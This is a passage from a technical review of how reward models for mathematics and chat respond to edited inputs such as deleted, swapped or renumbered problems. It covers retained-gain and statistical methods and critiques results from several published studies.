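The proof shows only that pairwise training doesn't determine the offset, so real models may still learn a sensible one. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, who give the same argument, warn that it doesn't predict how a trained model will score a response under the wrong prompt. They did find large differences in score level between prompts. On one set of rated responses, these differences made up 45% to 64% of the variance in the scores of three models trained on pairs, but almost none of the variance in human ratings. For three models trained on ratings, the share was still 34% to 57%, so the offset left free by pairwise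 training can't be the whole explanation.

### Retained gain

Best-of-N accuracy has a different weakness: its size depends on how good the language model already is. Retained gain corrects for this by asking what share of the improvement over a single sample survives the edit:

$$\text{retained gain} = \frac{A_{\text{edited}} - A_{\text{single}}}{A_{\text{unedited}} - A_{\text{single}}}$$

A_single is the accuracy of one sampled solution, and the other two terms are best-of-N accuracy when the reward model scores edited and unedited input. A value of 1 means that the edit did not change best-of-N accuracy, and 0 means that the reward model selects no better than chance on edited input. The value is negative if selection is worse than chance, and above 1 if the edit improved accuracy. A_single should be the average accuracy of the same N candidates, so that 0 corresponds to chance.

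| Invented problem set | Single sample | Best-of-N, unedited | Best-of-N, edited | Fall in accuracy | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 50% | 70% | 65% | 5 points | 0.75 |
| Easy | 95% | 97% | 95.5% | 1.5 points | 0.25 |

The edit lowered accuracy less on the easy set, but it removed three quarters of the reward model's contribution there. Accuracy can also have little room to fall on real data. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K, a single sample was right 95.7% of the time and best-of-16 96.9%, so even an edit that made the scores useless would have lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

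A small gain also makes the ratio noisy. On 1,000 problems, a gain of 1.2 points is 12 problems, so if three outcomes flip by chance, the retained gain changes by 0.25. With a gain of 20 points, the same three problems would change it by 0.015. If the gain could plausibly be zero, the ratio is useless, and the researcher should report the accuracies instead or use harder problems.

Landesberg's recovery rate divides the gain over a random choice by the gain that perfect selection would bring, and his judge recovered 21.0%. Dividing the recovery rate with edited input by the rate with unedited input gives the retained gain, because the gain from perfect selection cancels. Reporting both measures helps because a reward model can retain all of a very small gain.

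### Attaching uncertainty

The solutions to one problem are not independent observations. A test with 500 problems and 32 solutions each yields 16,000 score changes, but if differences between problems account for half of the variance in those changes, the variance of the mean is 1 + 31 × 0.5 = 16.5 times what it would be if they were independent. A confidence interval that assumes independence is then about four times too narrow.

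The researcher can compute a confidence interval by bootstrapping over problems. This means drawing 500 problems with replacement, keeping all the solutions to each one drawn, recomputing the measure, and repeating this perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each repetition should also redo any selection step, as in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's procedure, and recompute the denominator of the retained gain.

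The comparison should also be paired, meaning that the reward model scores the same solutions before and after the edit. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 problems falls from 70% to 68%. With two separate sets of problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.1 points, and the fall could easily be due to chance. With the same set, if 30 problems went from right to wrong and 10 went from wrong to right, the standard error would be about 0.6 points, and the fall would be unlikely to be due to chance.

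Testing many edits produces false alarms. Ten edits on 26 models make 260 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about 13 would be significant even if no edit had any effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which guards against false alarms but misses many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects. It sorts the L p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05 × k/L, and reports the effects with the k smallest p-values.

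### Reward Auditor

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these precautions in a hypothesis test. The test uses pairs in which one response is known to be better. For each pair, it converts the margin into a confidence between 0 and 1 with the Bradley–Terry formula, so any offset cancels, and records how far the confidence falls after the edit. The effect size is the mean fall divided by the standard deviation of the falls, so a mean fall of 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.20 gives 0.3.

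To get a p-value, they assume that without a systematic effect, a fall of any size is as likely as an equal rise. They flip the sign of each fall at random, recompute the test statistic, and repeat this B times. If c of the B results are at least as large as the real one, then

$$p = \frac{c + 1}{B + 1}$$

With 999 repetitions and 4 such results, p is 0.005. They reject a model only if p is below the threshold and the effect size exceeds a tolerance that the user sets, so a large sample can't make a trivial effect count as a failure. They define the tolerance as a fall in mean confidence but compare it with an effect size in standard deviations, so the units don't match.

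When many edits are tested, an adapted Benjamini–Hochberg procedure divides each test's threshold by the estimated probability that the edit has no effect. If the estimate is 0.5, the threshold doubles.

Zang and colleagues applied the test to 26 reward models under ten edits, five to the prompt (such as adding typing errors or an irrelevant web link) and five to the responses. On chat prompts, translating the responses significantly lowered confidence in 22 models, with effect sizes from 0.14 to 0.74. The test checks only for falls in confidence. Reformatting responses with headings and lists raised the confidence of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B by 0.489 standard deviations, a larger change than many of the reported falls, but the rise was not marked as significant.

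The method would have to be adapted for mathematics solutions. If a PRM's scores lie between 0 and 1, no margin can exceed 1, and the formula gives confidences only between 0.27 and 0.73. Converting the scores to log-odds first would fix that. Pairs from the same problem should have their signs flipped together, for the same reason that the bootstrap draws whole problems. The null hypothesis also has to match the edit. "No change in confidence" suits a reworded problem, but when the problem is deleted, a correct scorer should become much less confident that the solution ending in 30 beats the one ending in 15.

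## Deleting the problem or replacing it with another

If a solution restates its problem, deleting the problem should barely change a reward model's score, but the model should give the solution a low score when the problem is replaced with an unrelated one. Xu and colleagues tested both edits on four openly available reward models. Two are Skywork-o1 PRMs with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The other two are RLHFlow models built on Llama 3.1 8B, one an outcome reward model and the other a PRM. For the PRMs, they used the score of the last step as the score of the whole solution.

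The problems came from five collections (GSM8K, MATH500, OlympiadBench, GaoKao-2023-En and Minerva Math), which range from grade-school word problems to olympiad questions. Models from the Qwen2.5-Math and Llama 3.2 families wrote the solutions. To delete the problem, Xu and colleagues gave the reward model only the solution. To replace it, they shuffled the problems among the solutions, so that a solution to one problem appeared under another.

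### Changes in scores and rankings

Xu and colleagues measured score changes only for the smallest of the four reward models, the 1.5B Skywork PRM. It scored 32 sampled solutions to each problem, before and after each edit, on every collection except Minerva Math. They show the absolute changes as density plots and give no averages. Deletion moved the scores least on all four collections. Replacement moved them more, especially on GSM8K, and changing the numbers in the problem moved them most.

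With a correct scorer, the last two changes would be about the same size, because the solutions are the same and both edits make nearly every correct one wrong. The smaller change after replacement suggests that this PRM sometimes treats an unrelated problem much like a missing one and compares the solution with the problem more closely when the two look alike.

Xu and colleagues also had the same PRM rank 4, 8, 16 or 32 candidates per problem on MATH500 and OlympiadBench, and computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings before and after each edit. Deletion preserved the rankings better than any other edit they tried, while replacement changed them noticeably. They report that the correlation after deletion rises with the number of candidates, which they interpret as rankings becoming more consistent in larger sets. But we would expect the correlation to rise even if the edit did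 equal damage at every size, because the Spearman correlation of a small sample is biased towards zero. If the scores before and after an edit follow a normal distribution with a true correlation of 0.8, the expected Spearman correlation is 0.67 for 4 candidates and 0.77 for 32.

### How much of the best-of-N gain survives

The table gives the best-of-N accuracy for all four reward models, averaged over MATH500, GSM8K, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math, and the retained gain calculated from those averages. With a single solution per problem, the language model paired with the Skywork PRMs was right 64.4% of the time, and the much weaker one paired with the Llama reward models was right 24.8% of the time.

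| Reward model | N | Unedited | Problem deleted | Problem replaced | Retained gain, deletion | Retained gain, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork PRM, 1.5B | 4 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 65.0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| | 8 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.2 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| | 16 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 4 | 65.8 | 65.5 | 63.5 | 0.79 | −0.64 |
| | 8 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 64.4 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
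| | 16 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.5 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Llama outcome model, 8B | 4 | 31.8 | 29.8 | 25.4 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| | 8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 0.71 | −0.08 |
| Llama PRM, 8B | 4 | 29.5 | 29.1 | 23.1 | 0.91 | −0.36 |
| | 8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 | 0.77 | −0.20 |

(For the 7B Skywork PRM at N = 16, Xu and colleagues print an average of 64.7 after replacement, but their four accuracies average 64.5, which the table uses.)

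Deleting the problem lowers accuracy by at most 3 points, an effect Xu and colleagues call minor. But that loss is 7% to 50% of the accuracy gained by using the reward model. The 50% figure deserves little weight because the total gain in that case was only 1.8 points. The Llama models lost 9% to 29% of their gains, and these percentages are more stable because the gains were larger, between 4.7 and 10.4 points.

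The most favourable figure, 0.93 for the larger Skywork PRM, is less solid than it looks. On Minerva Math, deleting the problem raised accuracy from 39.3% to 41.9%, which is probably luck. On MATH500 it lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 84.0%, not far above the 83.2% of a single solution. Without Minerva Math, the retained gain is 0.67. The cleanest case is GSM8K with the Llama models, where there was much more to gain:

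| GSM8K, N = 8 | Single solution | Unedited | Problem deleted | Problem replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama outcome model | 54.0 | 74.7 | 68.6 | 53.8 |
| Llama PRM | 54.0 | 69.1 | 64.6 | 50.0 |

Here both models keep about 70% of their gain without the problem and none of it with the wrong problem.

A wrong problem wipes out the whole gain, but this isn't evidence of fragility, because a correct scorer would also score every candidate near 0 and choose among them arbitrarily. The exception is the 1.5B Skywork PRM, which kept between a third and a half of its gain. That fits the suspicion that it partly ignores unrelated problems, though its gains were only about 2 points. It could also have scored every candidate close to 0 but those with arithmetic errors slightly lower, which would preserve some of the ranking.

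Some of the values after replacement are below zero, which could mean that the reward model picked worse than chance but may be an artefact of the baseline. Xu and colleagues give their sampling settings for best-of-N but don't say how they obtained the single solutions used as the baseline. If the language model always chose its most probable next token for those, they may be more accurate than the average candidate, and even a random choice among candidates would give a negative retained gain.

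### PRM-BiasBench

Tiwari and colleagues tested the same two edits on PRM-BiasBench, a benchmark that they built from the human-labelled solutions in ProcessBench. It has eight kinds of edit, four that preserve the meaning and four that alter it. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, generated the edits and checked them, and people reviewed the cases in which a score moved by more than 0.5. The results cover two PRMs of 7 billion parameters, one of which is the larger Skywork model that Xu and colleagues used. Their summary table gives these mean changes in score, with standard deviations in brackets:

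| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Problem deleted | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Problem replaced | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |

By these figures, the Qwen model's scores change little when the problem is deleted and more when it is replaced with another, while the Skywork model's scores change equally in both cases. Since wrong solutions already score low and can't drop much, a mean drop of 0.32 may be substantial.

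The main text gives the opposite account, in which Skywork "reliably penalizes" replaced problems, with changes that peak around −0.8, and the Qwen model largely fails to detect them. The two accounts cannot both be right, because with a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, at most 15% of the changes can be −0.8 or lower, whatever the shape of the distribution. Skywork's entries for deletion and replacement also have the same mean and standard deviation, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Tiwari and colleagues have released the benchmark and code, so readers can recompute the averages to find out which PRM better detects replaced problems. In both accounts, at least one of the two PRMs clearly lowers its scores when the problem is wrong.

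The equal Skywork figures, if right, are consistent with the best-of-16 results of Xu and colleagues, in which Skywork lost little of its gain after deletion and nearly all of it after replacement. Deletion could lower the scores of all the candidates for a problem together, while replacement also scrambles their ranking.

### What the two edits can rule out

Xu and colleagues conclude from the small effect of deletion that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent and that the role of understanding the problem is "overstated". They also conclude from the large effect of replacement that consistency between problem and solution still matters. These conclusions are in some tension, since a model can detect an inconsistency with the problem only if it uses the problem.

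We can compare three hypothetical scorers. The first ignores the problem and checks only the solution's arithmetic. The second also checks whether the solution superficially matches the problem, such as by having the same topic and numbers, when a problem is given. The third scores solutions correctly.

| Imagined scorer | Problem deleted | Problem replaced | Solution that misreads its problem |
|---|---|---|---|
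| Ignores the problem | No change | No change | High score |
| Checks for a superficial match | Little change | Scores fall, choice near chance | High score |
| Correct | Little change, if the solution restates its problem | Scores fall, choice near chance | Low score |

The replacement results rule out the scorer that ignores the problem for three of the four reward models, and probably for the 1.5B Skywork PRM too. They don't distinguish the other two scorers, which respond alike to both edits. The stronger claim, that reward models don't check whether a solution answers its problem, therefore remains possible, though the loss after deletion is weak evidence against it. If the Llama outcome model had used the problem only to match topics, deleting it should have reduced the model's best-of-N gain only slightly, because all the candidates have the same topic. The gain fell by 29%, but part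 of that loss could come from the unfamiliar input, which needs separate controls.

Researchers on natural-language inference had a similar argument some years earlier. In that task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak and colleagues trained classifiers that never saw the premise. On one widely used dataset, such a classifier was about 69% accurate, roughly twice the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. The people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues in them, such as negations in contradictory sentences.

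A model trained on both sentences can use the premise even when the hypothesis alone gives it enough information to predict the label. Srikanth and Rudinger showed this in 2022 by editing premises so that the right label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. The model they tested had trained on a dataset full of clues in the hypothesis, but it still responded to the edited premises. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-Input Baselines* (2019), Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber showed that a dataset can also contain trivial patterns that appear only when a model sees both sentences, so a classifier trained on the hypothesis alone would fail even though the task is easy to cheat on.

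The hypothesis-only classifiers were trained on partial input, so their accuracy measures how well the dataset's labels can be predicted from the hypothesis alone. A deletion test differs because it gives partial input to a model trained on whole input, so the input is unfamiliar. A researcher could adapt the hypothesis-only design by training a second reward model on solutions without their problems and running best-of-N with both models. If the second model did nearly as well as the first, the candidates would contain few errors that require the problem to detect. A small drop in the first model's best-of-N performance after deletion would then be weak evidence about whether that model uses the problem, because the candidates themselves would explain it.

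### Chat responses under other prompts

Replies to chat prompts are a useful comparison, because many of them don't reveal what the user asked. A list of five vegetarian recipes may be exactly what the user wanted, or it may ignore a request for recipes with chicken. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored chat responses under eight conditions, including the original prompt:

| Condition | Input to the reward model |
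|---|---|
| Original | The response under its own prompt |
| Generic | The response under one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." |
| Prompt only | The original prompt with a stock reply in place of the response |
| Random | The response under each of four random other prompts |
| Nearest | The response under the four most similar prompts, by shared words or by embedding |
| Length-matched | The response under four random prompts of similar length |
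| Related task | The response under three related prompts that ask for something else |
| Paraphrase | The response under three rewordings of its own prompt |

The six main reward models have 7 to 8 billion parameters and score general helpfulness. On HelpSteer2, a set of chat responses with human ratings, replacing the prompt with a random one lowered scores by 3.2 to 3.7 standard deviations for five of the models and by 1.1 for the sixth, Tulu-3. Responses scored higher under their own prompt than under all four random ones in 88% to 99% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. Replacing the prompt with a related task lowered scores less, by 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations, which is consistent with the models responding to how badly the prompt fits.

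These drops could come from the prompts themselves, because a reward model may add an arbitrary offset to all scores for a given prompt, as the derivation for pairwise training showed. With random prompts drawn from the same collection, such offsets roughly cancel on average. The stock reply, "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help.", tests this directly because it fits any prompt equally well. With this reply, the original prompt scored above all four random ones 19% to 21% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. For related tasks, however, two models scored the original prompt with the stock reply above all three alternatives in 43% and 47% of cases, where chance is 25%, so part of their drop there has nothing to do with the response.

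Two harder variants come closer to a test of whether a response answers its prompt. One replaces the prompt with a sub-question, the other with a superset question that asks for more than the original did. They keep the topic and much of the wording:

| Replacement prompt | Mean drop, in standard deviations | Responses that scored higher under their own prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-question | 0.70 to 1.29 | 69% to 79% |
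| Superset question | 0.67 to 1.19 | 90% to 95% |

A response to the whole question usually covers the sub-question too, so there is less reason to lower its score. Under the superset question, the response leaves something unanswered and should score lower. All six models scored it lower in at least 90% of cases. The paraphrases suggest that new wording alone doesn't explain the drop. Across three rewordings of the same prompt, variation in a response's score made up only 1% to 5% of the total variance, a spread of about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. The drop may still come from a shallow cue, such as the question's greater length, but it is better evidence that the models use the prompt than a drop under a random prompt.

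The generic instruction is their counterpart to deletion, and here chat differs sharply from mathematics. In HelpSteer, an earlier collection with four rated responses to each prompt, the researchers measured how much higher the better-rated responses to a prompt scored. Under the original prompts, a rise of one standard deviation in the human rating went with a rise of 0.34 to 0.54 standard deviations in the score, depending on the model. Under the generic instruction, the range was −0.19 to 0.21, and for three of the six models the better-rated responses scored no higher than the others or lower. On HelpSteer2 the association weakened from a range of 0.27 to 0.52 to one of 0.07 to 0.23. The Llama reward models, by contrast, kept most of their best-of-N gain on mathematics without the problem. The difference is what one would predict if a mathematics solution carries most of its problem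 with it and a chat reply often doesn't. (The models and measures also differ, and the fixed instruction is itself an unusual prompt, so the comparison is loose.)

The training objective affects how strongly a model responds to a mismatch between prompt and response. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models on the same HelpSteer2 pairs with different objectives. At 1.7 billion parameters, wrong prompts lowered scores by about 2.8 standard deviations in models trained on ratings and about 2.0 in models trained on pairwise choices. The scores of the pairwise models fell even though pairwise training does not directly teach a model to penalize mismatches.

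They also tested three generative judges, which are ordinary language models instructed to rate a response and write the rating as text. On HelpSteer, replacing the prompt with a random one lowered the ratings from Qwen3-8B and from the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 by 2.1 to 2.9 standard deviations. In 86% to 96% of cases, the response was rated higher with its original prompt than with any of the four random ones. So these judges' ratings also depend on the prompt, at least enough to reflect a change of topic. Two closed judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, were run with the generic instruction, and the share of their score variance that lies between prompts changed by less than 0.06. Their ratings may still depend on the prompt, because responses to the same prompt resemble each other and can receive similar ratings under any instruction.

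### Separating the part of a score that ignores the prompt

Mao and colleagues reached a more pessimistic result by measuring margins instead of score levels. They computed the margin that QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model for chat, gave between the preferred and rejected responses in pairs from two of its training datasets. They then replaced each pair's prompt with others from the same dataset, and the margins stayed centred on their original values. They suggest that this happens because pairwise training only requires the margin within each pair to grow. Since nearly every pair contains different responses, a model can achieve this by learning which responses are good and ignoring the prompts.

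This is compatible with the large drops under random prompts. If a wrong prompt lowers both responses' scores by three standard deviations, the model is clearly sensitive to the mismatch, but the margin between the scores is unchanged. A reward model could thus penalise both responses for being off topic and still rank them by general quality. But the result covers one model on its own training data, where it may have memorised which response in each pair was preferred. The HelpSteer results suggest otherwise for several models. Under random prompts, the association between scores and human ratings within a prompt mostly shrank, and for three of the six models it turned negative.

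To measure the two influences, Mao and colleagues split each margin into a prompt-free part, which is the same under every prompt, and a prompt-related part, which is the rest. Let Δr(x) be the margin between two responses under prompt x. The prompt-free part d is the number that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(x \mid y_1, y_2)}\left[\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\Delta r(x) - d)}}\right] = \frac{1}{2}$$

The fraction is the Bradley–Terry formula. The margin left after subtracting d favours neither response on average over the prompts that could have produced the two responses. The left side falls steadily as d rises, so bisection can find d without an extra model.

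Jeff's problem gives a small example. Let the responses be the solution ending in 30 and the one ending in 15, and let the possible prompts be Jeff's problem and the version in which he takes the bus home, with equal weight. (The margins are invented.)

| Scorer | Margin, Jeff's problem | Margin, bus problem | Prompt-free part | Prompt-related part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the problem | +4 | −2 | +1 | +3 and −3 |
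| Ignores the problem | +4 | +4 | +4 | 0 and 0 |

The scorer that reads the problem has a slight general preference for the longer solution, but the part of its score that depends on the prompt is large enough to override it. The other scorer's score has no such part, so its general preference is not overridden.

The method has the same limitation as deletion. If the two responses restate Jeff's problem so fully that no other prompt could have produced them, the equation gives d = Δr(x), and the method counts the whole margin as prompt-free even if the scorer uses the whole problem.

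During training, Mao and colleagues update the reward model on pairs with small prompt-free margins and put the others back for later. They regard a large prompt-free margin as a sign of prejudice, for example in favour of long responses, and they report better generalisation than with standard training. Treating large margins this way makes sense for chat but less so for mathematics. A solution containing "6 × 5 = 35" is wrong whatever the problem, so a good scorer should have a large prompt-free margin against it.

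### A test with misread problems

Deleting the problem or replacing it with another does not show whether a reward model checks that a solution answers its problem. Solutions whose only error is misreading the problem would test this directly. Their arithmetic is correct, and their topic and numbers match the problem's, so a reward model that checks only these features will accept them.

The simplest version uses pairs of problems that differ in one condition and contain the same numbers. Jeff's problem and the bus version make such a pair, because both mention 3 miles and 5 trips. Each has a correct solution that is wrong for the other:

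| Solution | Jeff walks home | Jeff takes the bus home |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 = 6, 6 × 5 = 30 | Correct | Wrong |
| 3 × 5 = 15 | Wrong | Correct |

The reward model scores all four combinations. Let x and x′ be the two problems, and y and y′ their correct solutions. The quantity of interest is how far the margin between the solutions moves when the problem changes:

$$I = \big[r(x, y) - r(x, y')\big] - \big[r(x', y) - r(x', y')\big]$$

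For a correct scorer whose scores are probabilities, I is (1 − 0) − (0 − 1) = 2. A scorer that ignores the problem gives the same margin twice, so I is 0. Pairwise training leaves an offset in the scores undetermined, but this offset cancels within each bracket, and any general preference for one of the solutions cancels between the brackets. The test therefore works for both kinds of reward model, although the size of I can be compared across models only when their scores have the same scale.

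Counting correct choices avoids that issue. A scorer that ignores the problem always prefers the same solution, so it chooses correctly for exactly one problem in each pair, which gives it an accuracy of 50%. A scorer that guesses at random has the same accuracy, but it gets both problems right in a quarter of the pairs, while the first scorer never does. Reporting the share of pairs with both problems right alongside accuracy therefore distinguishes the two scorers.

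Scoring the two solutions without a problem also shows which one the reward model prefers by default, perhaps the longer one. The problem for which that preference is wrong is then the harder test, because the model can get the other problem right even if it ignores the text. Srikanth and Rudinger did something similar when they edited premises to see whether a model could overcome the answer it would guess from the hypothesis alone.

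The two problems must have different answers. Some solutions state the misread condition openly, as in "since he takes the bus home", and researchers should report these separately because a scorer could catch them by comparing single sentences. Superset questions in the chat experiments had a related weakness, since the new prompt was longer as well as more demanding. Here the researcher can avoid this by choosing pairs in which neither problem is consistently longer. Uncertainty should be computed over problem pairs. With 200 pairs, the standard error of the share of pairs that a model gets entirely right is at most about 3.5 percentage points.

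Invented pairs may not resemble the misreadings that language models produce on their own, so a second set should come from ordinary sampled solutions. A researcher could take the wrong candidates from a best-of-N experiment, check every calculation with a program, and keep those with no arithmetic errors. The researcher could then use the reconstruction method of Xue and colleagues to find which condition each solution may have overlooked, and have a person confirm it. For comparison, the researcher also needs wrong solutions to the same problems, each with only an arithmetic error. The test measures how often the reward model scores the correct solution above each kind of wrong one.

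Suppose a reward model scores the correct solution above one with an arithmetic error 95% of the time, but above one with a misreading of the problem only 55% of the time. Then its scores do depend on little beyond consistency, as Xu and colleagues believe. If both rates are high, its scores stay stable after the problem is deleted only because the solutions repeat so much of it.

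## Changing numbers in the problem or in the solution

Changing a number can make a correct solution wrong without changing the problem's topic or wording. "Numerical perturbation" covers three edits that test different things, though papers often treat them as one.

- If only the problem gets new numbers, the solution's arithmetic stays valid. A scorer can find the fault only by comparing the solution with the problem.
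- If one step of the solution gets a wrong result, a scorer can find the fault by checking the arithmetic, without the problem.
- If the problem and solution get the same new numbers, nothing is wrong and the score should stay. A fall would mean that the score depends on familiarity with particular values. This is a real possibility for GSM8K, which has been public since 2021 and may be in the training data of many models.

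| Edit | Problem | Solution | Expected answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 miles, 5 trips | 3 × 2 = 6, 6 × 5 = 30 | 1 |
| New number in the problem only | **4** miles, 5 trips | 3 × 2 = 6, 6 × 5 = 30 | 0 |
| Wrong result in one step | 3 miles, 5 trips | 3 × 2 = **8**, 8 × 5 = 40 | 0 |
| Wrong number copied into the solution | 3 miles, 5 trips | **4** × 2 = 8, 8 × 5 = 40 | 0 |
| Same new number in both | **4** miles, 5 trips | **4** × 2 = 8, 8 × 5 = 40 | 1 |

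The fourth row changes the solution, but it belongs with the second row because its arithmetic is correct and the mistake can be found only by comparing the solution with the problem. So an edit to the solution tests arithmetic only if it changes a calculated result, not a number taken from the problem.

### New numbers in the problem only

Xu and colleagues replaced the numbers in each problem with random values and kept the rest of the wording. This changed the scores of the 1.5B Skywork PRM more than deleting or replacing the problem did, and the changes were largest on GSM8K.

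A correct scorer would probably show the same pattern, because only correct solutions can lose much score, and they are most common on GSM8K. In the best-of-N experiments, single solutions from the 7B Qwen language model were right 95.7% of the time on GSM8K, 83.2% on MATH500 and 41.2% on OlympiadBench. A smaller model from the same family wrote the solutions for the number test, and its accuracy is probably also highest on GSM8K and lowest on OlympiadBench.

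Tiwari and colleagues made the same kind of edit in PRM-BiasBench. The mean score fell by 0.85 (standard deviation 0.25) for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and by 0.45 (standard deviation 0.30) for Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B. For both models, this was the largest mean change among the eight edits.

Changing numbers in the problem leaves the solution unchanged, so the whole change in reward must come from the edit to the problem. A solution that uses 3 miles when the problem gives 4 is wrong, so its reward should fall sharply. These results therefore count against Xu and colleagues' claim that the role of understanding the problem is overstated.

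The Qwen model's scores lie between 0 and 1, so a mean fall of 0.85 implies that the solutions averaged at least 0.85 before the edit and at most 0.15 afterwards. Replacing the whole problem lowered the same model's mean score by only 0.32. If both tests used the same solutions, those solutions still averaged at least 0.53 when paired with an unrelated problem. Like the 1.5B Skywork PRM, the Qwen model seems more sensitive to mismatches between a solution and its problem when the two look alike.

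### Matching digits or comparing quantities

The large falls may also occur because the scorer only matches strings of digits. Jeff's solution uses a 3 and a 5, and both appear in his problem. If the problem is changed to have an 8 and a 7 instead, a scorer could detect that the solution's numbers are missing from the problem without representing what any of them stand for. Its score might fall as far as a correct scorer's.

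*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in language models, though it did not test reward models. The study gave four small models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters) short addition problems with worked solutions and had them label each solution valid or invalid. Some solutions contained two numbers that disagreed, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." Given one such solution and one valid one, Qwen-2.5-1.5B labelled both correctly 61% of the time, and the other three models did so 88% to 99% of the time.

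Other solutions repeated the same wrong number, as in "5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples." On these, Qwen-2.5-1.5B labelled both solutions in a pair correctly only 12% of the time, usually calling the flawed one valid. The other models also had great difficulty, although all four could produce the right sum every time.

Bertolazzi and colleagues traced this to "consistency heads", attention heads that respond when the digits of the sum match those of the final answer. Attention heads are components that relate one part of a text to another. The consistency heads sit in the lower and middle layers of the network, but the correct sum becomes readable only in higher layers, too late for the check to use it. When the researchers copied activity from a high layer back into a low one, Qwen-2.5-1.5B became much better at detecting the repeated errors.

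In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) also recovered the correct sum from a model's internal activity, even when the model's output was wrong. So a model can contain the correct result without its verdict depending on it.

This makes digit matching plausible for the 1.5B Skywork PRM, which was built on a Qwen 2.5 model of the same size. But training on correctness labels may have changed how the PRM checks a solution. The consistency heads also compare two numbers within a solution, whereas digit matching would compare numbers in the solution with numbers in the problem.

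A researcher can separate the two explanations by writing the same quantity in another form, such as 1/2 for 0.5. A digit matcher's score should fall, and a correct scorer's should stay. The numbers need some care. If Jeff's walk is 0.5 miles, his solution begins "0.5 × 2 = 1", which happens to contain both digits of 1/2. A quarter of a mile avoids this. Suppose that the solution is always "0.25 × 2 = 0.5 miles. 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 miles. The answer is 2.5":

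| Distance in the problem | Right answer | Correct scorer | Digit matcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 miles | 2.5 | High | High |
| 1/4 mile | 2.5 | High | Low |
| a quarter of a mile | 2.5 | High | Low |
| 0.4 miles | 4 | Low | Low |
| 0.25 miles, but he takes the bus home | 1.25 | Low | High |

Only the first and fourth rows have counterparts in the published tests, and the two scorers agree on both. To summarise the others, let r₀ be the score in the first row, r_form the score after a change of form, and r_value the score after a change of value. For correct solutions, the researcher can report

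$$\text{share of the fall due to form} = \frac{r_0 - r_{\text{form}}}{r_0 - r_{\text{value}}}$$

The share is 0 for a correct scorer and 1 for a pure digit matcher. If the three scores are 0.90, 0.82 and 0.10, the share is (0.90 − 0.82) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.10, so digit matching explains little of the fall in score.

The score might also fall because fractions are rarer than decimals in the training data. A researcher can check this by writing the solution with fractions too. If the score is still low when the problem and solution both use 1/4, the mismatch between them isn't the cause. Software can confirm that a change of form preserves the answer. Shihab and colleagues, for example, labelled their solutions with SymPy, an algebra program that treats 1/2 and 0.5 as equal.

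A scorer that has learned to treat "1/4" and "0.25" as interchangeable strings would pass this test without understanding the problem. The last row of the table covers that case, because all the digits match but the answer is still wrong.

### Errors inserted into the solution

PRM-BiasBench also contains solutions with an inserted false assumption, such as the one above that a and b are both greater than 20. The mean score fell by 0.78 for the Qwen model (standard deviation 0.35) and by 0.15 for Skywork (standard deviation 0.30).

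In a figure caption in the same paper, Tiwari and colleagues write that the Qwen model "misses hallucinations", their term for these assumptions. This conflicts with the mean of −0.78. Their main text fits the mean better, describing one cluster of changes at −1 and another near 0. If every change were exactly −1 or 0, a mean of −0.78 would mean that the model missed 22% of the assumptions, and the standard deviation would be 0.41, not far from the reported 0.35. So the Qwen model probably misses a substantial minority of them.

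The small drop in Skywork's score is harder to judge. If the rest of the solution never uses the false assumption, the final answer is as likely to be right as before, so a model that estimates the chance of success, as Skywork does, need not lower its score much. Inserting a false assumption is therefore a fair test of a PRM that identifies the first error, but it is a fair test of Skywork only if the researcher also checks that the answer has changed.

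Shihab and colleagues corrupted half of their data by having a Llama 3 language model insert a calculation error, a reversed inference or a flipped sign into the middle of correct solutions. They then checked 200 of the corrupted solutions by hand. The final answer was wrong in all 200, and the style matched the original in 98%, so a scorer could not easily spot the corruption by its wording.

Math-Shepherd's initial correlation of 0.381 with correctness, mentioned earlier, comes from this data. It means correct solutions scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher than wrong ones. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a wrong solution would outscore a correct one in more than a quarter of randomly chosen pairs.

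### Benchmarks of step errors

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) is the largest collection of inserted errors, with 6,216 cases in nine categories. To create them, GPT-4o rewrote correct solutions from PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset of Lightman and colleagues, to contain faulty steps. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and found the modification correct in over 92% of those.

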